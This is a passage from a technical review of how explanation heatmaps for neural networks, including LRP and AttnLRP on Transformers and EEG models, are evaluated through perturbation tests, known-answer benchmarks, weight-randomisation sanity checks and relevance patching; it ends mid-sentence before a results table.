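The team took 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced 100 squares in each image, or 15.7% of it. LRP scored highest on all three collections. On one collection, heatmaps based on the size of the gradient did worse than a random order of squares.

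AOPC also depends on the images and the model. Every method beat the random order by a smaller margin on cluttered scenes, where evidence lies almost everywhere. When Samek and colleagues tested one network at several stages of training, AOPC rose with the network's accuracy, so a low score can reflect a poor model as well as a poor heatmap.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model reads the review "a truly wonderful film" and its logit for "positive" is 5. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A heatmap gives "wonderful" a relevance of 3, "truly" 1.5, "film" 0.5 and "a" 0. The table shows the logit as the words disappear, first from the top of this ranking and then from the bottom:

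| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Least relevant first | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the drops from 5 are 0, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, so the AOPC is their average, 3.3. In the second row, a good heatmap should keep the logit high for as long as possible. Ali and colleagues ran this test in reverse, adding words to an empty input with the most relevant first, which corresponds to reading the row from right to left.

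The area between the curves is the difference between the two averages, 3.5 − 1.7 = 1.8. If another heatmap ranks "truly" above "wonderful", and the logit is 3.5 without "truly" and 1 with only "truly" present, the averages become 3.1 and 2.0, and the area shrinks to 1.1.

The test uses only the order of the relevance scores, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the result. A good result therefore supports a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others, but not how much more. It also does not show what a signal means, such as whether the voltages at an electrode near the eyes come from the eyes or the brain.

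### Why the area between the curves is steadier

Write A for the average output along a curve. The combined score is

ΔA = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first)

A random order gives the same average in both directions, so its expected score is zero whatever replaces the removed parts. In the example, suppose each blank itself lowers the logit by a further 0.5, whichever word it replaces. The averages fall to 0.7 and 2.5, so the area between the curves is still 1.8, but the AOPC rises from 3.3 to 4.3 even though the heatmap is the same.

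Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed this score in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* to make comparisons more consistent. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) adopted it because the ranking of explanations from either order alone can change with the type of replacement.

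Results from *AttnLRP* for the image Transformer ViT-B-16 show how misleading it can be to test only one removal order. The table includes three other methods. Gradient-weighted attention, introduced by Chefer and colleagues in 2021, multiplies attention weights by their gradients. AtMan suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and measures the effect. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

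| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.48 | 7.67 | 6.19 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 4.01 | 6.22 | 2.60 |
| AtMan | 5.57 | 6.27 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.63 | 3.58 | −0.04 |

(The two areas for gradient-weighted attention differ by 2.21, not by the published 2.60, but it comes second either way.)

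SmoothGrad's ranking of pixels is no better than chance, because the logit falls just as fast when its lowest-ranked pixels are removed first as when its highest-ranked pixels are. A test that only removed the most relevant pixels first would have placed SmoothGrad second. The logit probably falls quickly in both orders because SmoothGrad's heatmaps are noisy and scatter the removed pixels across the image, which may do more damage than removing the same number in one block. Subtracting one curve from the other corrects for this damage only if it is similar in both orders.

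### The results from 2024

*AttnLRP* used this score to compare its method with others on 3,200 ImageNet photographs and on two sets of 4,000 texts. For images, the test set pixels to zero. For text, it set the whole vector of a token to zero. The language model LLaMA 2, in its 7-billion-parameter version, classified movie reviews from IMDB and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. Higher scores are better, and scores in different columns are not comparable:

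| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| Constant-attention LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant-attention LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
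| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP ranks first in every column, but the reasons differ between columns. On images, the γ-rule accounts for 96% of its gain over the original constant-attention method, and sending relevance through the softmax accounts for the other 4%.

Two larger image Transformers show the same pattern. On ViT-L-16, the γ-rule raises the score from 4.96 to 6.97, and the attention rule raises it further to 7.17. On ViT-L-32, the corresponding scores are 4.07, 5.99 and 6.06. The attention rule's gain of 0.07 there is not much larger than the standard error of 0.04 on each score.

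The attention rule matters more for text, where AttnLRP uses the ε-rule throughout. *AttnLRP* replaced the constant-attention rules one type of layer at a time. On the movie reviews, changing the rules for attention raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09, and then splitting relevance equally at the gates in the feed-forward layers raised it to 2.50. The same two changes raised the Wikipedia score from 7.85 to 9.49 and then to 10.93. About half of the improvement in LLaMA 2 comes from the gates, which a standard feed-forward layer like LaBraM's does not have.

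Attention rollout scored well below zero on both text tasks, meaning that removing the tokens it ranked lowest hurt LLaMA 2's predictions more than removing the ones it ranked highest. A random ranking would have been a better guide to which tokens the model used.

### Comparisons since 2024

Later studies each tested a different set of methods, so they have not shown that one is best overall. In 2025, the position-aware LRP of Bakish and colleagues usually outperformed AttnLRP, with small margins on LLaMA 3 8B.

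Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested their own method, LTP, on Llama-3.1-8B. They set the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the probability of the correct next word, then did the same with all the other tokens. The difference between the two results, averaged over different numbers of tokens, is similar to the area between the curves. LTP scored highest on all three datasets:

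| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain attention weights came second on every dataset. They almost matched LTP on question answering, where the answer usually lies in one short span that the model has to attend to. LTP's lead was large on sentiment, which is spread over many words of a review.

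Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP in the comparison, although LTP closely resembles it. LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and holds the normalization fixed. By default, it weights the paths through the values, queries and keys at a half, a quarter and a quarter, as AttnLRP does. AttnLRP would therefore probably have scored close to LTP, but nobody has published that test.

In a 2025 image test on ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias removed four patches at a time and replaced them with a blurred version of the image. AttnLRP and DynamicLRP tied at 1.46. Of the older methods, Integrated Gradients scored 0.10 and Input×Gradient was indistinguishable from a random order. Integrated Gradients scored about a fifteenth as much as AttnLRP in this test, compared with a quarter as much in the 2024 test. LRP led both times, but the size of its lead depended heavily on how the researchers ran the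 test.

### Inputs the model never saw

When part of an image is removed, the model's output can fall because that part held information or because the model was not trained on images with missing parts. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared several attribution methods with random masking to separate these effects, and found that both contribute.

This test can favour the wrong heatmap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a test on two image networks in which Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall in the network's output, but the curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. The pixels removed first may have been those whose removal most disrupted the prediction, rather than those that showed the object. LRP did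 not have this problem.

One remedy is to make the altered inputs look more natural. The same review did this by filling each hole from the surrounding pixels, a technique called inpainting. Removing parts in random order is also a useful control, since it shows how much damage the holes do by themselves.

A more thorough solution is ROAR (remove and retrain). Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

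Retraining takes a lot of computation, because each attribution method and each amount of removal needs its own model. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, warn that existing evaluation strategies can require prohibitive amounts of computation and still produce conflicting rankings. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the heatmaps for dogs always trace a dog, the retrained model can recognise a dog from the outline of the missing pixels.

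Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new model's accuracy shows how much useful information is left in the images, whereas a heatmap is supposed to show what the original model used. A compromise is to train the model from the start on images with patches missing at random. Missing patches are then part of the training data and their positions reveal nothing about the class, but the heatmaps explain this specially trained model rather than an ordinary one.

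### The choice of replacement

Removing a pixel really means replacing it with something else, and the choice can reverse the result. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested three methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Lower scores are better:

| Replacement | LRP | Gradient-based saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
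| Blurring | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first. Both replacements are common in published work, so a researcher could choose the one that favours their preferred method without it looking unusual. A replacement can also be unsuitable for some inputs. For example, setting pixels to zero does not change a black background.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under many settings and combining the ranks, so that no single choice decides the outcome. The area between the curves is a safeguard that takes less computation, since it needs only one extra curve. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report such choices, including how they define the absence of a feature.

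### Inputs that stand in for each other

If two parts of an input carry the same information, removing one may not change the output. Suppose a review contains the words "superb", "brilliant" and "fun", where either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to add 3 to the logit and "fun" adds 1, for a total of 4. Removing "superb" leaves the logit at 4, so the word seems irrelevant. Removing "fun" lowers it to 3, so "fun" seems more important than "superb", even though "superb" alone gives a logit of 3 and "fun" alone gives only 1.

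Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse this kind of conflict. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the selected words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words, and lower is better:

| Selected word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
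| "fun" | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Comprehensiveness favours "fun", while sufficiency favours "superb". Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures. The third, infidelity, tests the size of the scores as well as their order, by using them to predict how the output will change when the input does. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. Removing the most relevant parts first resembles comprehensiveness and removing the least relevant first resembles sufficiency, so the area between the curves mixes the two.

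A practical response is to remove related parts together. Removing both "superb" and "brilliant" lowers the logit from 4 to 1, which shows that the pair matters but not how to divide the credit between them. Retraining makes this problem worse. If the original model relied on only one of two equivalent cues, a model retrained without that cue can learn to use the other, and its accuracy will make it seem that the first cue never mattered. The same problem arises in EEG because neighbouring electrodes record overlapping signals.

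### Tuning a method to the test

Samek and colleagues argued that the perturbation test does not depend on conservation and so does not favour LRP. This argument is weaker if researchers also use the test to choose LRP's rules. *AttnLRP* chose its γ values by searching for the highest perturbation score, then reported the same kind of score as evidence of faithfulness. The search also set the γ values for constant-attention LRP, so the comparison between AttnLRP and constant-attention LRP, which shows a small difference, is fair. *AttnLRP* also tuned the settings of SmoothGrad, AtMan and the rollout methods, but did no comparable tuning for Integrated Gradients or Input×Gradient.

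The best protection is to choose the settings on one set of inputs and report the score on another, preferably with a different replacement for the removed parts. Settings that work for several models are also reassuring. Separate searches for ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 found the same γ values that *AttnLRP* used for ViT-B-16, which were 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for linear layers outside attention. But when Lee and Millan Arias tested ViT-B-16 on other images, with their own software and blurred replacements, they set γ to 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for linear layers.

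## Testing heatmaps against known answers and randomised models

Removal tests alter the input, so their results depend on what replaces the missing parts. Two other kinds of test leave the input intact. In one, researchers use a task where they know where the evidence is and check whether the relevance falls there. In the other, they randomise the network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes.

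### The subject of a verb

In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. Arras and colleagues used this rule to build a benchmark of about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each, at least one noun of the opposite number, such as "cabinet", stands between the subject and the verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong form.

They tested two sizes each of three language models: BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. BERT reads the whole sentence with the verb hidden, while the other two read only the words before the verb. The models chose the right verb form 92% to 97% of the time, and they evaluated heatmaps only for these predictions. A parsing program identified the subject, which was usually a single token.

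The heatmaps explain the difference between two logits:

logit(predicted verb form) − logit(opposite verb form)

This leaves only the evidence for "are" over "is". Suppose the difference is 4 and a method divides it as follows (the numbers are invented):

| the | keys | to | the | old | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 |

The top-2 hit rate counts a heatmap as correct if the subject is among the two tokens with the highest relevance, as it is here. Another measure is the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. A stricter measure is the share of tokens with the expected sign, which is positive for the subject and zero or negative for every other token. Only "keys" and "cabinet" have the expected sign, so this almost ideal heatmap scores 33%, less than the 50% that random scores average. In the benchmark, every method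 except Gradient×Input did worse than random on this measure, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure's assumption about signs was wrong.

The top-2 hit rates are more informative:

| Model | Random scores | Gradient×Input | Constant-attention LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.080 | 0.292 | 0.688 | 0.775 | – |
| BERT-large | 0.080 | 0.212 | 0.560 | 0.641 | – |
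| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.277 | 0.321 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.365 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 |

ALTI-Logit adds up what each layer contributes to the final vector. Like constant-attention LRP, it holds the attention weights fixed, but it does not trace the feed-forward layers' contributions back to the input. It was the best method on GPT-2, where AttnLRP came last of the three. On the larger Llama model, AttnLRP had a clear lead and ALTI-Logit fell well behind both versions of LRP.

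Arras and colleagues do not know why the ranking depends on the model family, since most of the components are similar. The gates in Llama's feed-forward layers may contribute, because AttnLRP and constant-attention LRP treat them differently. They can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also beats constant-attention LRP on BERT, which has no such gates. LaBraM has standard feed-forward layers, like BERT and GPT-2, so it is hard to tell from the benchmark which version would suit it.

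The order of the methods also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, constant-attention LRP put 37% of its positive relevance on the subject and ALTI-Logit put 34%, the reverse of their order in the table. AttnLRP's heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B usually rank the subject near the top, but even they put only 39% of their positive relevance on it.

All these scores assume that the model uses the subject to choose the verb form, but other words can also show whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "these keys", "these" is already plural, and BERT can also see what follows the verb, as in "are heirlooms". If a model relied on such words, a faithful heatmap would highlight them and score lower. A hit rate below 1 may therefore reflect the model's strategy as well as the method's errors. High scores are easier to interpret. AttnLRP has no information about grammar, so it could hardly find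 the subject in 88% of Llama's sentences, against 24% by chance, unless the model used the subject and the method detected this.

The known answer can also be wrong. A 2023 version of this benchmark used the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. After Arras and colleagues corrected this, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small, measured by how highly it ranked the subject, rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

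### Planted signals in simulated EEG

Real EEG rarely has a known answer to check a heatmap against, apart from special cases such as detecting heartbeats. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) therefore used simulated EEG. Their software places a signal at a chosen point in a model of the head and computes the voltages it would cause at 62 electrodes over one second. Simulated sources elsewhere in the brain add background noise.

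They trained a separate convolutional network for each of three tasks. The table gives the networks' accuracy at the lowest and highest of five noise levels, where the signal-to-noise ratio was −3.5 and −23 decibels:

| Task | What distinguishes the classes | Guessing | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Timing, sign or source of a brief deflection | 25% | 99.5% | 73.7% |
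| Spectral | Frequency of a burst of rhythmic activity | 25% | 98.0% | 42.0% |
| Spatial | Source in the left or right half of the brain | 50% | 99.0% | 71.7% |

They then compared twelve attribution methods. For the temporal and spectral tasks, they measured how much of the relevance fell within the planted signal. DeepLIFT, which passes back the difference between a neuron's output and its output for a reference input, scored highest on both. LRP and Gradient×Input were close behind.

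For the spatial task, they compared each map of the head with the signal's true pattern across the electrodes. LRP scored well, but GradCAM and ScoreCAM, which build coarse maps from a late convolution layer, scored higher. GradCAM's performance fell faster than the other methods' once the signal-to-noise ratio dropped below −19 decibels.

LRP's heatmaps may be faithful to the network despite their lower spatial score. A source in the brain affects every electrode, but a network may need only a few of them to tell left from right, and it may use others just to cancel noise. A faithful map would then match the full pattern poorly, while a smooth map that spreads relevance widely would match it better.

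The spectral task is also less demanding than its name suggests. Only the frequency of the bursts identifies the class, because their timing and strength vary in the same way in all four classes. But a heatmap scores well if it highlights when the burst occurs, even if it doesn't show which frequency the network detected.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or LRP for EEG, but their evidence comes from a network with six convolution layers and ReLU activations. Because the network used ReLU, LRP with the ε-rule and Gradient×Input gave very similar heatmaps, as expected. LRP's good result therefore largely reflects the performance of Gradient×Input, which was close to random on GPT-2 in the subject–verb benchmark. A method can find planted signals in a small convolutional network and still fail in a Transformer. The study lists Transformers among the models to include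 in future comparisons.

*Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) found that heatmap quality varied from one recording to the next, even for methods that did well overall. It evaluated seven methods, including LRP, on three sets of real EEG recordings and two small convolutional networks. Because there was no known answer, the researchers set random points of a recording to zero and checked whether the summed relevance of those points predicted the change in the output.

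### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no known answer. They compared a network's heatmaps before and after replacing its weights with random numbers. This replacement erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be explaining that learning.

The cascading version of the test scrambles the top layer first and works down to the input. Another version scrambles a single layer and keeps the rest intact. A related test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its heatmaps with the original network's.

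When the weights of the image network Inception v3 were randomised, heatmaps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, showed no change. An ordinary edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug that had made guided backpropagation look completely unaffected even in the lowest layers, but they confirmed that randomising the last layer left the method's heatmaps identical.

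For Gradient×Input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues included the signs of the scores when they compared heatmaps. The sizes of the scores remained correlated with the originals after they had randomised several blocks of the network, and the outline of a bird was still visible. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, and an image multiplied by noise still looks like the image.

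The same effect could mislead EEG researchers. Suppose one electrode near the eyes records 50 microvolts during a blink, and two over the hand area record 5 and 4. The gradients here are invented:

| | Near the eyes | Hand area, first | Hand area, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.02 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Gradient×Input, trained | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
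| Gradient×Input, scrambled | −15 | 1 | 0.4 |

The trained network relies mostly on the hand area. The scrambled network has learned nothing, but its largest score is near the eyes because the voltage there is so large. Positive and negative scores from random weights may cancel when averaged over many recordings. Averaging their absolute values prevents this, so the resulting map could highlight the eyes even for an untrained network. Computing the same map for a scrambled copy would show how much of the pattern comes from the voltages alone.

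Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal ran both randomisation tests on their simulated EEG. Heatmaps from LRP, DeepLIFT and Gradient×Input changed substantially after they scrambled the weights or the labels. Gradient maps, the most common kind in the EEG studies they reviewed, stayed very similar, so the gradient failed on simulated EEG even though it had passed on photographs.

Part of this disagreement comes from the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained one network to identify the first and another to identify the second. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed. Researchers could apply this design to EEG by training the same architecture on the same recordings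 to predict something else, such as the person's identity, and checking whether the map of the head changes.

### Why some LRP rules ignore the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the randomisation test to LRP and explained why some of its rules fail. The problem arises when a rule passes on only positive shares, as the z⁺-rule does. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, while the second passes on 30% and 70%. The table follows relevance that starts entirely on one neuron or entirely on the other:

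| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the first neuron | All relevance starts on the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.56) | (0.42, 0.58) |

After five layers, the two results differ by less than 0.003. Each layer averages the relevance a little more, so the product of the layers' matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. The upper layers, which make the final decision between classes, can then change only the overall strength or sign of the heatmap.

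Negative shares prevent this. If each neuron passes 2 to the neuron directly below it and −1 to the other, relevance of (1, 0) becomes (2, −1) and then (5, −4), while (0, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and then (−4, 5). The two remain distinct, but each layer produces larger positive and negative scores that largely cancel, which is what makes LRP-0 heatmaps noisy.

The αβ-rule, one of the original LRP rules, sets this balance directly. It divides relevance among the positive contributions and multiplies their shares by α, and does the same for the negative contributions with −β, where α − β = 1. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 2 and −1, its inputs receive (1, 0) when α = 1 and β = 0, which is the z⁺-rule. They receive (2, −1) when α = 2 and β = 1, and (5, −4) when α = 5 and β = 4.

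Sixt and colleagues tested these settings on the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started with random relevance vectors near the top of the network and measured how similar the vectors became on the way down:

| LRP rule | Does the heatmap become independent of the upper layers? |
|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (z⁺-rule) | Yes, and fastest |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Less so on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
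| LRP-0 in dense layers, αβ-rule in convolutions | Partly on VGG-16, yes on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 throughout | No |

They also changed the class being explained without altering the network. With the z⁺-rule, VGG-16's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such a heatmap may still mark the parts of the image that contain useful features. It describes these methods as showing the input information that a network uses, not a score for each input. But such a heatmap cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

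The problem can go unnoticed because most photographs in standard collections show one object. If a picture contains only a cat, a heatmap that highlights the cat looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. It may also do well in a removal test, since removing the cat lowers the logit for "cat".

This affects the choice of γ, because a high γ makes the γ-rule almost identical to the z⁺-rule. A γ of 1,000 worked well for SwinV2-Tiny in a removal test, but it would shrink the negative share in the example from −0.67 to −0.0005. If many layers used such a high γ, the heatmap could become almost independent of the class and still score well in the removal test. Comparing heatmaps for two logits would reveal this.

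The rules that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used for LaBraM should largely avoid the problem. Of these, only the w²-rule excludes negative shares, and they applied it to just one layer, while it takes several layers of averaging to erase the differences.

### The case against ranking methods this way

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped introduce LRP, defend it against this kind of test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that a heatmap should depend on the model's weights, but dispute that a larger change after scrambling the weights means a better method.

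Binder and colleagues start from two tests that rank heatmap methods in opposite orders. On 1,000 photographs, heatmaps from guided backpropagation and several LRP variants changed less when the model was randomised than those from the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, which is the worse result in that test. When the researchers instead replaced the highest-ranked image regions with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and LRP substantially outperformed the gradient methods.

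One reason is that noisy heatmaps score well on the randomisation test. Researchers often compare the two heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is close to zero when the patterns in two images do not vary together. Two maps of unrelated random noise therefore get a nearly perfect score, although neither explains anything. This gives noisy gradient methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

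The other reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons has outputs at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, there is at most about a 3% chance that random weights give the first group a positive total contribution and the second an even larger one.

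In the EEG example, the large score near the eyes may therefore accurately describe the scrambled network, whose output does depend heavily on the electrode there. The score still doesn't show what the trained network learned, so the scrambled copy remains a useful comparison.

Skip connections, as residual connections are called in image networks, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues write the output approximately as

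f(x; θ) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the scrambled weights and B is the part of the signal that bypasses them. When they scrambled one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the logits stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP heatmap hardly changed. Relevance that had passed through the scrambled convolution changed a great deal, but most of the relevance had taken the skip connection. A heatmap that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had changed only a little.

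Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be pass or fail, depending only on whether the heatmap responds to scrambling. They also recommend comparing signed scores, because taking absolute values hides much of the change. Integrated Gradients, for example, seemed to fail the original test but passed when other researchers kept the signs.

These arguments undermine rankings based on SSIM, but they address only part of Sixt and colleagues' criticism. The comparison between "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" involved no scrambling, so neither skip connections nor surviving signals explain why the two heatmaps were the same. The heatmaps also contained little noise, which makes their similarity stronger evidence for the criticism. Applying the z⁺-rule throughout a deep network remains a poor way to explain a choice between classes.

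### Few tests on Transformers

Nearly all this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and the few published randomisation tests on Transformers mostly cover methods other than LRP. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests its own method for image Transformers, which divides a logit among parts of the image and pairs of parts. When the researchers replaced the model's learned class prototypes with random ones, accuracy on bird photographs fell from 92% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation with the original explanations fell from 1 to 0. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reports that the heatmaps built into its own model had low similarity to the originals after randomisation.

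*Playing the Network Backward* comes closest to testing LRP on a Transformer. It treats the backward calculation as a set of random routes from the output to the input and measures how far the routes differ between a trained network and a scrambled one. The routes differed clearly even when the two heatmaps looked alike. This supports the claim that the calculation depends on the weights, but it does little to help someone who sees only the heatmap. The test also held attention constant and left the query, key and value matrices unscrambled, so it does not cover AttnLRP's rule for the softmax.

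With the ε-rule, AttnLRP is a modified form of Gradient×Input and keeps negative shares, so its heatmaps should not converge to a single pattern. Scrambling one layer should change a faithful heatmap only partly, because of the residual connections. Scrambling the whole network should thoroughly change the signs, though large voltages may still stand out if researchers look only at the sizes of the scores. Testing these rough theoretical predictions on LaBraM would take one extra forward and backward pass per recording for each scrambled copy.

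### Passing without explaining the network

Some methods would pass these tests without explaining the model. A grammar parser that always highlights the subject would get a perfect score on the subject–verb benchmark without using the language model. Averaging enough simulated EEG recordings from one class would reveal the planted deflection without any neural network. Both would fail the randomisation test, because their maps don't depend on the model's weights. Random noise generated from the weights would pass the randomisation test, but it would find the subject only by chance.

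If a method passes both kinds of test, its heatmaps depend on the network and highlight the right evidence when the network has learned the intended cue. The subject–verb results show that a method that succeeds on one family of models may fail on another. It may also fail on a network that has learned an unintended cue, which is when researchers most need a heatmap. Testing for that requires a task in which the known answer is itself a shortcut. For this reason, Arras and colleagues suggest complementing their benchmark with synthetic tasks, in which researchers can control which shortcuts the data contains.

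## Relevance of neurons and components inside language models

LRP also assigns relevance to every hidden unit it passes through on its way back to the input. Researchers can use these scores to rank neurons, attention heads and layers by how much they contributed to an output. They can then check the ranking by changing a unit's activation and seeing how the output changes. Unlike a removal test on the input, this leaves the text intact, but setting a neuron to zero can also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

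### A neuron for cold places

*AttnLRP* tried this on neurons in the feed-forward layers of the language model Phi-1.5. Each neuron's activation scales its own row of weights, and the layer adds the result to the token's vector. Comparing that row with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". Outside the first three layers, the most relevant neurons were mostly in the middle of the network, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about low temperatures, and its weights favoured words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". For another prompt, "Children love to eat sugar and", the most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18, whose weights favoured words about sweets.

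The researchers then switched off the cold neuron, strongly amplified the sweets neuron and gave the model the words "Ice bears live in the". The model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness and sand changed the continuation to "desert".

This demonstration uses two prompts and three neurons. The paper reports no success rate and no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. It also doesn't show what the model writes when only the cold neuron is switched off, which would have directly tested whether "Arctic" depended on that neuron. Strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes sweets could make the model mention a candy store even if the cold neuron had never mattered.

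### Estimating the effect of a swap

Activation patching is a more systematic test. It replaces a component's activation on one prompt with the same component's activation on another. Suppose the original prompt is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second prompt exchanges the two names, so the right answer becomes "John". With L as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", the effect of component n is

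c(n) = L(original prompt, with n's activation from the second prompt) − L(original prompt)

If the swap greatly lowers L, the component helped the model choose "Mary". Each component needs its own forward pass, so testing many of them takes a lot of compute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small alone.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient:

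c(n) ≈ (n_second − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduce relevance patching (RelP), which keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ, the unit's relevance divided by its activation. The amount of computation stays the same.

The earlier normalization example shows why this can help. Normalization turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). If a patch changes the 3 to 0, the output becomes (−1, 1), so the first value falls by 2. Attribution patching predicts no change because the gradient is zero. With the standard deviation held at 1, the LRP coefficient is 0.5, so RelP predicts a fall of 1.5. But RelP isn't always closer. If the patch changes the 3 to 2, the output is still (1, −1), so attribution patching correctly predicts no change, while RelP predicts a fall of 0.5.

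Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object. They used eight models, four of which appear here. The numbers are correlations with the true effects, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

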